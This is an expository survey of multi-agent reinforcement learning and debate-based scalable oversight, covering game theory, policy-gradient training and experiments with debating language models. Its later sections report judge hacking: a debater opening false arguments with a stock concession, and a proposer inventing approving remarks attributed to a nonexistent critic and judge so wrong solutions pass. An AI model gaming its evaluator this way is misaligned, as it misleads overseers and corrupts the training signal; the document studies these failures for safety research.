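# Multi-agent reinforcement learning as a testbed for safety and cooperation in language-model systems

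## Background: games, learning agents and weak judges

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and reward, and each agent's actions affect the others' rewards. Its applications include programs that play Go and poker. AI safety researchers use it because many proposals for supervising AI systems, or for getting them to cooperate, amount to the rules of a game. For example, two models might argue in front of a judge, or two agents might each decide whether to take advantage of the other. Such a proposal implies a prediction about how the players will behave once they are good at the game, and training agents in the game is a way to test that prediction.

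### Markov games

The standard model is the Markov game. At every step the agents observe the current state and each picks an action. Those actions, together with chance, fix the next state and each agent's reward. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write the whole thing in one line:

$$(\mathcal{N}, \mathcal{S}, \{\mathcal{A}^i\}, \mathcal{P}, \{R^i\}, \gamma)$$

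In order, these are the agents, the states, the actions open to each agent $i$, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, each agent's reward function, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

An agent's policy assigns a probability to each available action in each state. The return from step $t$ is the discounted sum of the agent's rewards from then on, $G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$. The value of a state is the agent's expected return from that state, and the advantage of an action is how much higher or lower the expected return is if the agent takes that action instead of following its policy. With one agent, these quantities depend on that agent's policy and a fixed environment, but with several agents they depend on every agent's policy, which causes most of the problems described later in this section.

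A language model continues a text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and it fits the scheme fairly easily. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes the state as the text so far, the action as the next token, and the policy as the model itself. In a game between two models, the text so far includes whatever the other model wrote.

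### How a policy learns from reward

The experiments in the coming sections mostly use some form of policy gradient. The oldest version, REINFORCE, goes like this: let the policy play an episode through, compute the return after each action, then shift the network's weights so that actions followed by high returns become more probable. In symbols, each update follows

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

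where $J$ is the expected return, $\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in weight space that makes the chosen action more likely, and $A_t$ is the advantage, which sets how far to go and with which sign. The formula never requires anyone to differentiate through the rules of the game. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out, running the policy and observing the rewards is enough. So anything that produces a number can serve as the reward, including another model's opinion.

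Plain REINFORCE uses the raw return in place of the advantage, which makes learning noisy. If every reward is positive, the updates push every action upward, good or bad, and only the differences in the size of the pushes carry information. Subtracting a baseline from the return removes much of this noise. The baseline can be any quantity that doesn't depend on the action. It leaves the average update unchanged because action probabilities always sum to one, so an equal push on all of them cancels out.

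The natural baseline is the value of the state, and for years the usual practice was to train a second network to estimate it. That is expensive when the policy is a language model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) gives two reasons: the value network is typically about as large as the policy, and the reward usually arrives only at the last token, which makes it hard to learn an accurate value for every token before it. The alternative that paper introduced, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), drops the second network. The model answers the same question many times (64 times in the DeepSeekMath runs), and the average reward of the group becomes the baseline:

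$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose a group has four answers, one right with reward 1 and three wrong with reward 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all four are right, or all four wrong, nobody differs from the mean and the question teaches nothing. (There is also a plainer form, which *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) gives, that subtracts the mean and skips the division.)

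This recipe is impractical for games with several turns, because the prompt at each turn contains the whole conversation so far, and sampling a fresh group of continuations every time takes too much compute. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) instead play whole games in groups. They compare an agent's return from step $t$ in one game with its average return from step $t$ in the others. All the games in a group start from the same random seed and so share the same chance conditions, which means any difference in return comes from what the agents did.

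### Zero-sum, cooperative and mixed-motive games

Agents' rewards can relate to each other in three ways. In a fully cooperative game, the agents share one reward function, so a central controller could run them as a single decision-maker. In a zero-sum game, the rewards add up to zero, so with two players one side's gain is the other's loss. Games whose rewards add up to another constant, as when a judge splits one point between two debaters, can be treated in much the same way. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that shifting a reward by a constant typically leaves the equilibrium strategies unchanged. All other games are general-sum, or mixed-motive, games, in which agents have some reason to help each other and some reason not to.

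A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing only its own policy. Zhang and colleagues note that a Markov game with finitely many states and actions always has at least one equilibrium and may have several. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone.

The prisoner's dilemma is the stock example. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect:

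| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 each | you 0, other 5 |
| **You defect** | you 5, other 0 | 1 each |

When the game is played once, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, and it earns the players 2 points in total, whereas mutual cooperation would earn them 6. Games in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does are called social dilemmas.

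Suppose the same two players meet repeatedly, with no known last round, and one plays tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's previous move. With a discount factor of 0.9, the other player does best by always cooperating, which is worth 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 + …, or 30. Defecting forever earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, for a discounted total of 14. Alternating between defecting for 5 and cooperating for 0, so that the tit-for-tat player cooperates again, earns about 26.

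Steady cooperation is the best choice only if a player gives enough weight to future rounds, though. Alternating does better once the discount factor falls below two thirds, and a player who cares still less about later rounds does best to grab the 5. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium of the repeated game, because the best reply to a player who always defects is to always defect. A player who always cooperates fares worst of all, because a learning opponent will discover that it can take the 5 every round. An agent should therefore cooperate with cooperators and stop when the other side doesn't cooperate.

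### Equilibria exist, but training may not reach them

When a single agent learns alone, its environment stays fixed. When two agents learn in the same game, each is part of the other's environment, so that environment changes with every update. Zhang and colleagues call this non-stationarity. Convergence proofs for single-agent methods assume a stationary environment, so they no longer apply. An agent that treats the others as fixed (naive multi-agent training) may never converge, though Zhang and colleagues add that such agents sometimes do well enough in practice.

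In rock-paper-scissors, two learning agents can fail to settle on the equilibrium, which is to play each move a third of the time. If one player leans towards rock, the other's updates favour paper, then the first player's updates favour scissors, and the pair can keep cycling around the equilibrium indefinitely. Zhang and colleagues report a related failure in general-sum Markov games, where methods that learn by estimating the value of actions can fail to reach any stationary equilibrium. This led theorists to define a "cyclic equilibrium", in which the agents rotate through a fixed set of policies.

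Cycling also causes forgetting. In self-play, where a policy trains against itself, the latest version may beat a recent version but lose to an older one. One remedy is to keep a buffer of old copies and draw some opponents from it, as Piche and colleagues do. A policy may also work well only with the partners it trained with, so researchers run cross-play, which pairs agents from different training runs or checkpoints.

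Smooth convergence does not guarantee a good outcome. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, naive training tends to settle on mutual defection, both in small networks and, as Piche and colleagues found, in language models.

This matters for safety arguments because much of the theory describes how agents behave *at* equilibrium. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sketches how a developer could argue that a system trained by debate is safe. The developer must defend four claims, including that training reached an approximate global equilibrium of the game and that the system rarely makes mistakes at such an equilibrium. Proving the second claim does not help if training is still cycling rather than converging.

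### Scalable oversight, debate and consultancy

Scalable oversight is the problem of how a weaker overseer can supervise a more capable system. In training, this means finding a way to reward the right behaviour when the overseer can't reliably tell which behaviour is right.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) group tasks by how hard they are for people to supervise. People can demonstrate some tasks, and a model can learn these by imitation. Other tasks, such as a robot's backflip, are ones people can't perform but can judge by the result, so a model can learn them from reward. In the hardest group, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the human judge to notice. For these tasks, they propose having a second model point out the flaw and letting the first model respond.

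In debate, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, and each agent is trained to maximise its chance of winning. Irving and colleagues give the example of a person asking where to go on holiday. One agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge can start with no knowledge of passports, and needs to hear only the line of argument the agents chose to contest, not every argument about every destination.

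The argument depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. If that holds, honesty is the winning strategy. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical question whose answer could differ between settings, and I think most of the experiments that follow are best read as tests of it for particular questions, players and judges.

Many later experiments use an asymmetric version in which a proposer offers a solution, a critic assesses or attacks it, and the judge decides whether to accept it.

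The usual baseline is consultancy, which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) traces to work by Michael and colleagues in 2023. A single model argues for an answer and the judge may question it, but no opponent argues back. This makes it a one-player game, whose outcome is whether the judge approves. There are two versions. In the first, the experimenter assigns the consultant its answer, which is wrong half the time. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) acknowledges that this probably makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat. In the second, open consultancy, the model argues for whichever answer it prefers, so a win over this baseline is stronger evidence for debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) likewise lets the proposer write its own solution, so that the comparison isolates what a critic adds.

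### When the reward is a judge's verdict

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's judgements, usually through a reward model that predicts them. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback uses a model's judgements instead. In the simplest arrangement, a frozen language model (one that isn't trained alongside the players) reads the exchange and votes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) sample their judge eight times for each exchange and average the votes. If six of the eight votes favour the proposer, the proposer gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

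The policy gradient reinforces whatever the judge rewards, and the judge makes systematic mistakes. If it tends to prefer long or confident answers, training will produce such answers whether or not they are right. This is called reward hacking, or judge hacking when a judge's verdict sets the reward. These biases are well known, and people warn against them in the judge's instructions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reproduces a well-known prompt that instructs the judge to disregard the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. Trainers also commonly penalise the policy for moving far from its starting model, which limits how much it can exploit the judge's errors.

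Reward hacking raises the reward just as real improvement does, so detecting it requires the true answers. Kenton and colleagues check whether the judge's verdicts still track correctness as training proceeds, and they count a decline as hacking. A verifiable reward needs no judge because it compares the final answer with a known correct one, but the questions that motivate scalable oversight don't come with known answers.

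Debate in the sense of Irving and colleagues is a training procedure that uses the contest to set rewards, in the hope that the model becomes more inclined to give good answers. They note that after training it is enough to take the opening answer and skip the argument. The term "debate" is also used for prompting several models to discuss a question and then vote on it. That happens at answer time and changes no weights, so any improvement does not last beyond the discussion. Other experiments stage debates among models that have not been trained to debate and measure how often the judge is right. The results are evidence about the quality of the reward signal at the start of training, but not about how the players will affect that signal after a few hundred updates.

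### Two senses of "testbed"

Researchers use the word "testbed" in two senses. In the older sense, a testbed is a toy game, played by small networks, that stands in for the situation of interest. Irving and colleagues had agents argue over images of handwritten digits by revealing single pixels, since the language models of 2018 could not hold a debate worth judging. Such games take little compute, so an experimenter can run them many times and inspect everything. But the players have no language and no prior habits, so results may not carry over to language models.

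In the newer sense, language models themselves train in the game, on questions whose true answers the experimenter knows but keeps out of the reward. Kenton and colleagues do this with competition-style mathematics. The judge alone determines what the debating models learn, as it would on a question nobody could mark, and the experimenter uses the answer key only to measure the results. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes a related idea called "sandwiching", in which a weak supervisor oversees a stronger model and experts more capable than the supervisor check the outcome. The setup is artificial because the experimenter picks questions that have checkable answers and then trains the models as if they had none, and a critic may find it easiest to expose errors on just these questions.

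Social dilemmas between language models don't quite fit either description, because they have no hidden answer. The payoff table serves as the answer key, because it shows what the agents could have earned together and so how much they lost by failing to cooperate.

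## Debate when the judge cannot see the evidence

Testing whether a weak judge can supervise a stronger system requires a system stronger than the judge. Few existed in 2018, so Irving and colleagues gave their debaters information that the judge lacked, which they described as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". Researchers kept this information asymmetry when they moved from images to text, and it greatly affects what their results mean.

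### Why honesty should win

A debate follows a single line of argument, so the judge never sees the complete case for an answer. Honesty should still win, because a debater who opens with a false answer has to support it with at least one false claim, and that claim with another, while the opponent chooses which claim to challenge. If the opponent keeps challenging a false claim, the dispute narrows until the judge can check it unaided. A debater who expects this does better to open with a true answer.

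The judge therefore has to rule against a debater if even one of their claims is refuted, which human judges may find unnatural. Irving and colleagues point out that in competitive debate between people, speakers instead lose marks for leaving any of the other side's points unanswered.

To make the argument exact, they replace the judge with an algorithm $H$ that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. The questions such a judge can settle then depend on how many statements it hears:

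| Statements | Condition for "yes" | Class of questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | $H(q)$ | P |
| One | $\exists x\, H(q,x)$ | NP |
| Two | $\exists x\, \forall y\, H(q,x,y)$ | $\Sigma_2$P |
| Polynomially many | $\exists x_0\, \forall x_1 \dots H(q,x_0,x_1,\dots)$ | PSPACE |

In the second row, some statement $x$ convinces the judge, and in the third, some $x$ convinces the judge whatever the opponent replies. PSPACE contains every question that a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, but nobody has proved it.

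Their example is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 170 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. She must also state how many lie below 500. If she correctly says 95, her claim about the upper half is false, and Bob points to that half. She now has to split it at 750, Bob again picks the false part, and after about ten halvings they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. A range up to a 300-digit number would take about a thousand halvings.

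Bob has much more work to do than the judge, because he has to know the true count at every step and no known method finds it in polynomial time. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) identifies this as a limit of the 2018 framework, in which the honest side must be able to simulate a deterministic AI system for exponentially many steps. The paper introduces protocols in which the honest side needs only polynomially many steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. These protocols also cover systems that behave randomly.

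Irving and colleagues call the complexity results "analogies only". The theorem assumes perfect play, which training may not produce, and a judge that never errs on the final small question. They suggest that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' ability limits debate, and that nobody knows whether people are above that threshold.

### Arguing over a hidden digit

The only experiment with a machine judge in "AI safety via debate" used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network, trained to recognise a digit from a few of its nonzero pixels, chosen at random, and then frozen. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four.

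In the debate, both players saw the whole image. One had to argue for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing one nonzero pixel at a time, up to the limit. The winner was the player whose digit the judge then scored higher.

The players chose their pixels by Monte Carlo tree search, without any learning. This planning method tries out many possible continuations of a game and favours the moves that lead to wins. Each move used 10,000 trials, with the judge scoring the end positions. The experiment therefore approximates perfect play against a known judge, but it does not test whether a neural network could learn to play that well.

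| Pixels revealed | Random pixels | Debate, liar may switch digits | Debate, liar commits to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

In the last column, the liar won an image if any of the nine possible lies succeeded, so the honest player had to beat all of them. Much of the improvement came from making the liar name a digit in advance, which let the honest player choose pixels that ruled out that digit. When the liar did not have to commit and won if the judge chose any wrong digit, four pixels and an honest first move gave 51.0%, barely better than random pixels.

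The lies that did succeed mostly involved 8s and 9s. For instance, it was easy to pass a 5 off as an 8. Irving and colleagues attributed this to the rule that players could show only nonzero pixels, which prevented the honest player from pointing to an empty spot where an 8 would have had ink.

The players could not lie about a pixel, either. Debate needs some evidence of this kind. In the paper's example, two people cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever shows it.

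### From pixels to quotations

In the text version, the judge sees quotations from a story instead of pixels from an image. Most of the studies use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, many of them science-fiction stories of about 6,000 tokens. They mainly use its hard questions, which readers with unlimited time got right but most readers with 45 seconds to skim the story got wrong. One debater defends the right answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. From 2023 on, software marked which quotations really came from the story, so the judge could at least trust those.

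The first attempts did not make human judges more accurate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), judges read one written argument for each answer. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments, which did not help either. The judges could look at the story for a short time, so they did not depend entirely on the debaters.

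In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues hid the story completely from the judge, let the judge ask questions and decide when to stop, and recruited most of their debaters from a university debating team. This time judges were correct 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy (p = 0.04). With GPT-4 as the debater, they found no difference. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues then found a clear gain from debate between language models. They sampled up to 32 arguments at a time and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive, rather than training the debaters.

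| Study | Debaters | Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | – | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | – | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The judge became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. This was encouraging for training debaters on the judge's verdict.

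*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* found that across nine tasks, debate helped mainly when the debaters had an article that the judge lacked. In those cases, debate beat a judge working alone but did not beat giving the judge the article. When nothing was hidden, as in mathematics and logic tasks, debate gave a weaker judge a small advantage or none over answering unaided.

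### Training Claude to debate

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) reports an early attempt to train debaters on a judge's verdict, with versions of Claude 2 as both debater and judge.

The debates had a single turn. One model wrote an argument for each answer without seeing the other argument, and the judge read both. The reward came from the judge's logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities. If the judge gave answer A a score of 2.0 and answer B 0.5, the argument for A earned +1.5 and the argument for B earned −1.5. PPO, a policy-gradient method, then made arguments like the one for A more likely. Early runs added a reward from a general preference model, but this proved unnecessary.

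The judge learned at the same time, by supervised training on the right answers to the 1,586 training questions. Radhakrishnan also trained a "blind" judge, which saw the question and the two answers but no arguments. On 500 held-out questions, the results were:

| Training step | Judge | Blind judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

Each figure for the judge averages over the whole pool of debaters, weak and strong, so the rise from 73.1% to 77.7% measures what training did for the judge and does not prove that debate training works. The debaters did get better at winning, but Radhakrishnan found no strong relation between a debater's skill and the judge's accuracy, and suggests that the models of the time may not have been capable enough. A blind judge, which never saw an argument, was right two thirds of the time, so either the wording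 of the answers hinted at which was correct or the model had seen some of the passages before.

Training the judge also hid a problem. In initial runs with a frozen judge, the debater learned to win more often by opening its arguments for wrong answers with a stock concession that the other answer might appear correct at first glance, but that this one has better support on a closer look. This judge hacking stopped mattering once the judge trained alongside the debater, but that training used the answer key. Irving and colleagues had warned against training the judge jointly with the players because it assumes that somebody already knows the truth. To get around this, Radhakrishnan proposes training a judge on questions with known answers, freezing it, and then training debaters on a new kind of question. This study doesn't test that last step, because its held-out questions came from the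 same dataset as its training questions.

### Self-play against a calibrated judge

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael kept the judge frozen throughout debate training and found the effect Radhakrishnan had looked for.

They fine-tuned the judge because off-the-shelf GPT-4-Turbo gave overconfident probabilities and agreed with a consultant 72% of the time even before the consultant was trained, although the consultant was right only half the time. A judge that agreed this often would have made consultancy look worse than it needed to. The fine-tuning data was about 1,600 debates and consultancies from the studies by Michael and Khan, with human judges' verdicts and stated confidence as the targets. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate and better calibrated. When it put 70% on an answer, the answer was right about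 70% of the time.

The debater was much smaller, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and a context long enough to hold a whole story. It first learned to imitate debate speeches by humans and GPT-4, then improved through self-play with a modified form of direct preference optimisation (DPO). This method learns from pairs of texts, one better than the other, and does not use a policy gradient.

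To get the pairs, they picked one side of a debate and had it write two speeches at each turn instead of one. After two turns, this gives four versions of the debate and three pairs of speeches. A second-turn speech gets the judge's final confidence in that side as its score, and a first-turn speech gets the average over the two debates that follow from it. For two speeches with scores $C_0$ and $C_1$, the training target is the probability

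$$P = \sigma\big(\gamma\,(C_0 - C_1)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\gamma$ is 7 for debate. If one speech leaves the judge 80% confident and the other 60%, the target is about 0.80, which means the model should prefer the first speech with 80% probability. Standard DPO would aim for certainty however small the difference. The model's own preference is

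$$P_\theta = \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_0)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_0)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability the model now gives to speech $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability it gave before self-play. Training moves $P_\theta$ towards $P$. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the model drifts from its starting point, and a small extra term raises the probability of the better speech. Training ran for two rounds, each adding 7,512 pairs from 1,252 questions. The reward did not use the answer key.

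By the end of training, the debater's estimated chance of beating an average checkpoint had risen from 31% to 67%. Judge accuracy on 433 test questions rose by 4 percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶). This gain is modest but unlikely to be due to chance.

They compared debate with three forms of consultancy:

- Single consultancy is the usual version with an assigned answer, except that the judge asks no questions.
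- In ensembled consultancy, the judge scores a separate consultancy for each answer, and the experimenter averages the results.
- In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' speeches together, though neither consultant has seen the other's.

All three forms of consultancy used the same model, which was trained to win at single consultancy. Averaged over the training checkpoints, the judge was right 68% of the time with single consultancy, 72% with ensembled, 75% with double and 77% with debate. The judge's accuracy did not rise reliably in any of the three forms of consultancy as the consultant became more persuasive.

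Most of debate's nine-point lead over single consultancy disappears once the judge hears a case for both answers. Debate beats two speakers who ignore each other by only two points, and even that gap may not come from rebuttals, because the debaters and consultants were also trained differently. In a further test, judges were as accurate after one-turn debates, where neither side can reply, as after two-turn debates. Arnesen and colleagues conclude that either their debaters were not really refuting each other or the refutations did not help the judge. This is a problem for the 2018 argument, which relies on refutation.

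Competition changed what the models learned to write. After self-play, the debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words than before. The consultant quoted less after training, and it took nearly all the quotations in its second speech from its first. Its tactics also worked less well on a different judge. Across checkpoints, the correlation between win rates with the trained judge and with an untrained GPT-4o was 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants. An opponent seems to make it harder to win by exploiting one judge's peculiarities.

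### Retrieval or reasoning

If the judge has seen none of the story, almost any relevant quotation will help. Two debaters might improve its accuracy just by finding and quoting the passages that favour their answers. The judge can then answer from a few well-chosen lines much as it would have after reading the whole story.

Khan and colleagues tested something close to this by letting the debaters use only quotations, only arguments, or both. The model judge was most accurate with quotations alone. Adding the debaters' own arguments lowered its accuracy because they helped the dishonest side more, and accuracy was lowest with arguments alone. Extra rounds of debate did not help model judges. The two training studies fit the same pattern. In Radhakrishnan's runs, the amount of quotation stayed roughly constant and better debaters did not clearly help the judge, while in the later study, quotation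 nearly doubled and accuracy rose. The two studies differ in too many other ways for this comparison to be conclusive.

The human debates are the best evidence on the other side. Michael and colleagues report that debates revealed an average of 3.5% of the story and consultancies 5.8%, yet judges did better with the debates. They suggest that a claim becomes more believable when a well-informed opponent had the chance to refute it but couldn't. Still, which lines the judge sees may matter more than how many. In 52% of the mistaken verdicts in consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and an opponent would have quoted it. Skilled people may benefit from refutation in a way that an 8-billion-parameter model doesn't, but retrieval could also explain much of the advantage they get from debate.

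The quotation checker matters as much as the debaters. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without it, the dishonest side could invent a story in which its answer was right, and the judge would have no way to tell. Many hard questions have no equivalent of a verified quotation. In a proof, for example, the judge can read a flawed step but may struggle to recognize the flaw. Later training experiments in mathematics therefore let the judge see everything the debaters see.

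### Assigned sides

In the original proposal, each debater chooses its own answer, and both may choose the same one. Irving and colleagues saw this as an advantage, since nobody has to lie and the designers are not deliberately training a deceiver. In their own experiment, however, they assigned the answers to test honesty against the best available lie, and the QuALITY studies mostly did the same. Assigning sides guarantees a disagreement and gives the judge no advance hint about which answer is right. But in half of the training speeches, the model then defends a false answer and gets more reward when the judge believes it.

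Honest debaters may also win partly because companies train their models to be honest assistants, which could make the models worse at defending wrong answers. Khan and colleagues found that their debaters often conceded when they had to defend the wrong answer. In the study by Michael and colleagues, human judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant was lying and only 74% of the time when it was honest, apparently because its lies were so unconvincing. The advantage of honest debaters could shrink as training makes models better at arguing for anything.

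*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* partly restored the debaters' choice of answer. In its open debate setup, one debater defends the answer it would have given anyway and the other has to oppose it. The judge did slightly worse than in open consultancy when the first debater had chosen correctly, but much better when it had chosen wrongly. A weak judge's verdicts in open debate would therefore be less likely to reinforce a model's existing mistakes. However, the models in that study had no debate training, and in both studies that did train debaters, the experimenters assigned the answers. Those two studies measure how often the judge picks the right side, but because the debaters never chose an answer, the results can't show whether winning debates improved the models' own answers.

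## Debate as the training reward in mathematics

In two experiments from 2026, a proposer model writes its own solutions to mathematics problems and defends them against a critic before a weaker judge. Because the proposer writes the solutions itself, these experiments can show whether winning debates improves a model's own answers.

The proposer's solutions improved in both experiments. In the first, by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, the judge stayed reliable as training went on. In the second, reported in *Research Update: RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking* by Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), the judge rejected a growing number of correct solutions.

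### One model in two roles

Kenton and colleagues train a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play both proposer and critic, with a different prompt for each role. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays frozen. The problems resemble those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students. On its own, the judge solves 66.7% of the validation problems. The model being trained starts slightly below that level and soon exceeds it, much as a new model might surpass the older model that supervises its training.

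Each player reasons before writing, and neither its opponent nor the judge sees that reasoning. The judge decides only whether the proposer's final answer is correct. This can be harder than marking a proof, because a judge that finds a mistake in the argument must still work out whether the answer is correct despite it.

Each player's reward is its share of the judge's eight votes. Averaging the votes reduces the effect of random variation, but it can't correct a mistake the judge makes every time.

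In a game with several turns, the trainer also has to work out which turn deserves credit for a win. For each problem, it picks one turn at random. The policy plays any earlier turns once, then writes several alternatives for the chosen turn, and the debate continues from each alternative to a verdict. The trainer updates the weights using only these alternatives. If it picks the critique, for example, all the alternative critiques attack the same solution, so differences in solution quality can't affect how they compare. About half of each batch trains the proposer and half trains the critic.

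For comparison, Kenton and colleagues trained the same model without a critic, so the judge read only the solution. They also trained it on a verifiable reward to estimate how much training could improve the model if the judge never made mistakes.

### Measuring the judge

Counting how often the judge is right can hide judge hacking. A judge that accepts every solution is right whenever the proposer is, so it looks better and better as the proposer improves. Kenton and colleagues instead use the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely the verdicts track the answer key:

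$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of right and wrong solutions the judge accepts, and $c$ and $d$ are the numbers of right and wrong solutions it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

Suppose that 75 of 100 solutions are right, and that the judge accepts 65 of those and 10 of the 25 wrong ones. Its verdicts are correct 80% of the time, and their Matthews correlation coefficient with the true labels is 0.47. If the proposer then learns to persuade the judge to accept 74 of the right solutions and 23 of the wrong ones, the judge is still correct 76% of the time, but the coefficient drops to 0.17. Kenton and colleagues count a falling coefficient as reward hacking.

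### A small gain that lasts

At its best point in training, each version of the model reached the following accuracy on the validation problems:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Adding a critic therefore recovered a little under half of what the model lost by learning from a judge instead of the answer key:

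$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 45\%$$

This percentage is uncertain because the answer-key figure comes from a single run, while the other figures combine three runs without a critic and four with one. If the answer-key run's true peak were 75.9%, the lower end of its 95% interval, the same two-point gain would make up about two thirds of the gap. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

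They consider it more important that the gain lasted. Without a critic, accuracy peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising, whereas with a critic it levelled off and stayed there. On questions without an answer key, a developer can't tell when accuracy peaks and so doesn't know when to stop training. The 72.6% in the table is the accuracy that someone with the answer key could get by stopping at the peak, and a developer who trained past it would end up with less.

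Without a critic, the proposer learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or of an imaginary critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

One problem from these runs concerns a secretary who always types the letter on top of a pile. The boss adds nine letters during the day, in numerical order. By lunchtime the secretary has typed letter 8, and the question is how many different typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The proposer assumed that letter 9 always comes next. That leaves only the choice of which of the first seven letters are still in the pile, so it answered $2^7 = 128$. But the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or it may arrive later in the afternoon. If $k$ of the first seven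 letters remain, there is one order without letter 9 and there are $k+1$ places to insert it, so the right answer is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{7} \binom{7}{k}(k+2) = 704$$

After giving its answer, the proposer wrote a long series of approving remarks and attributed them to the critic and the judge, although this game had no critic. The judge repeated the proposer's steps and accepted the solution.

Proposers that faced a critic did not pick up this habit, though they still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The critic learned to point out steps that the proposer had skipped or failed to justify, which often convinced the judge. It also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, which won it a few votes but rarely a majority. In one debate, the proposer derived a lower bound for a quantity and assumed the quantity could reach it. The critic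 briefly explained why it couldn't, and the judge checked the claim and rejected the solution.

A steady win rate in self-play can mean that both players have stopped improving or that they are improving at the same speed. To tell these apart, Kenton and colleagues ran cross-play between slightly earlier and later checkpoints. The proposer improved for roughly the first 40% of training and the critic for the first 25%, with no clear cycling afterwards. Accuracy levelled off at about the time the proposer stopped improving. Kenton and colleagues can't explain why accuracy stopped short of the answer-key result.

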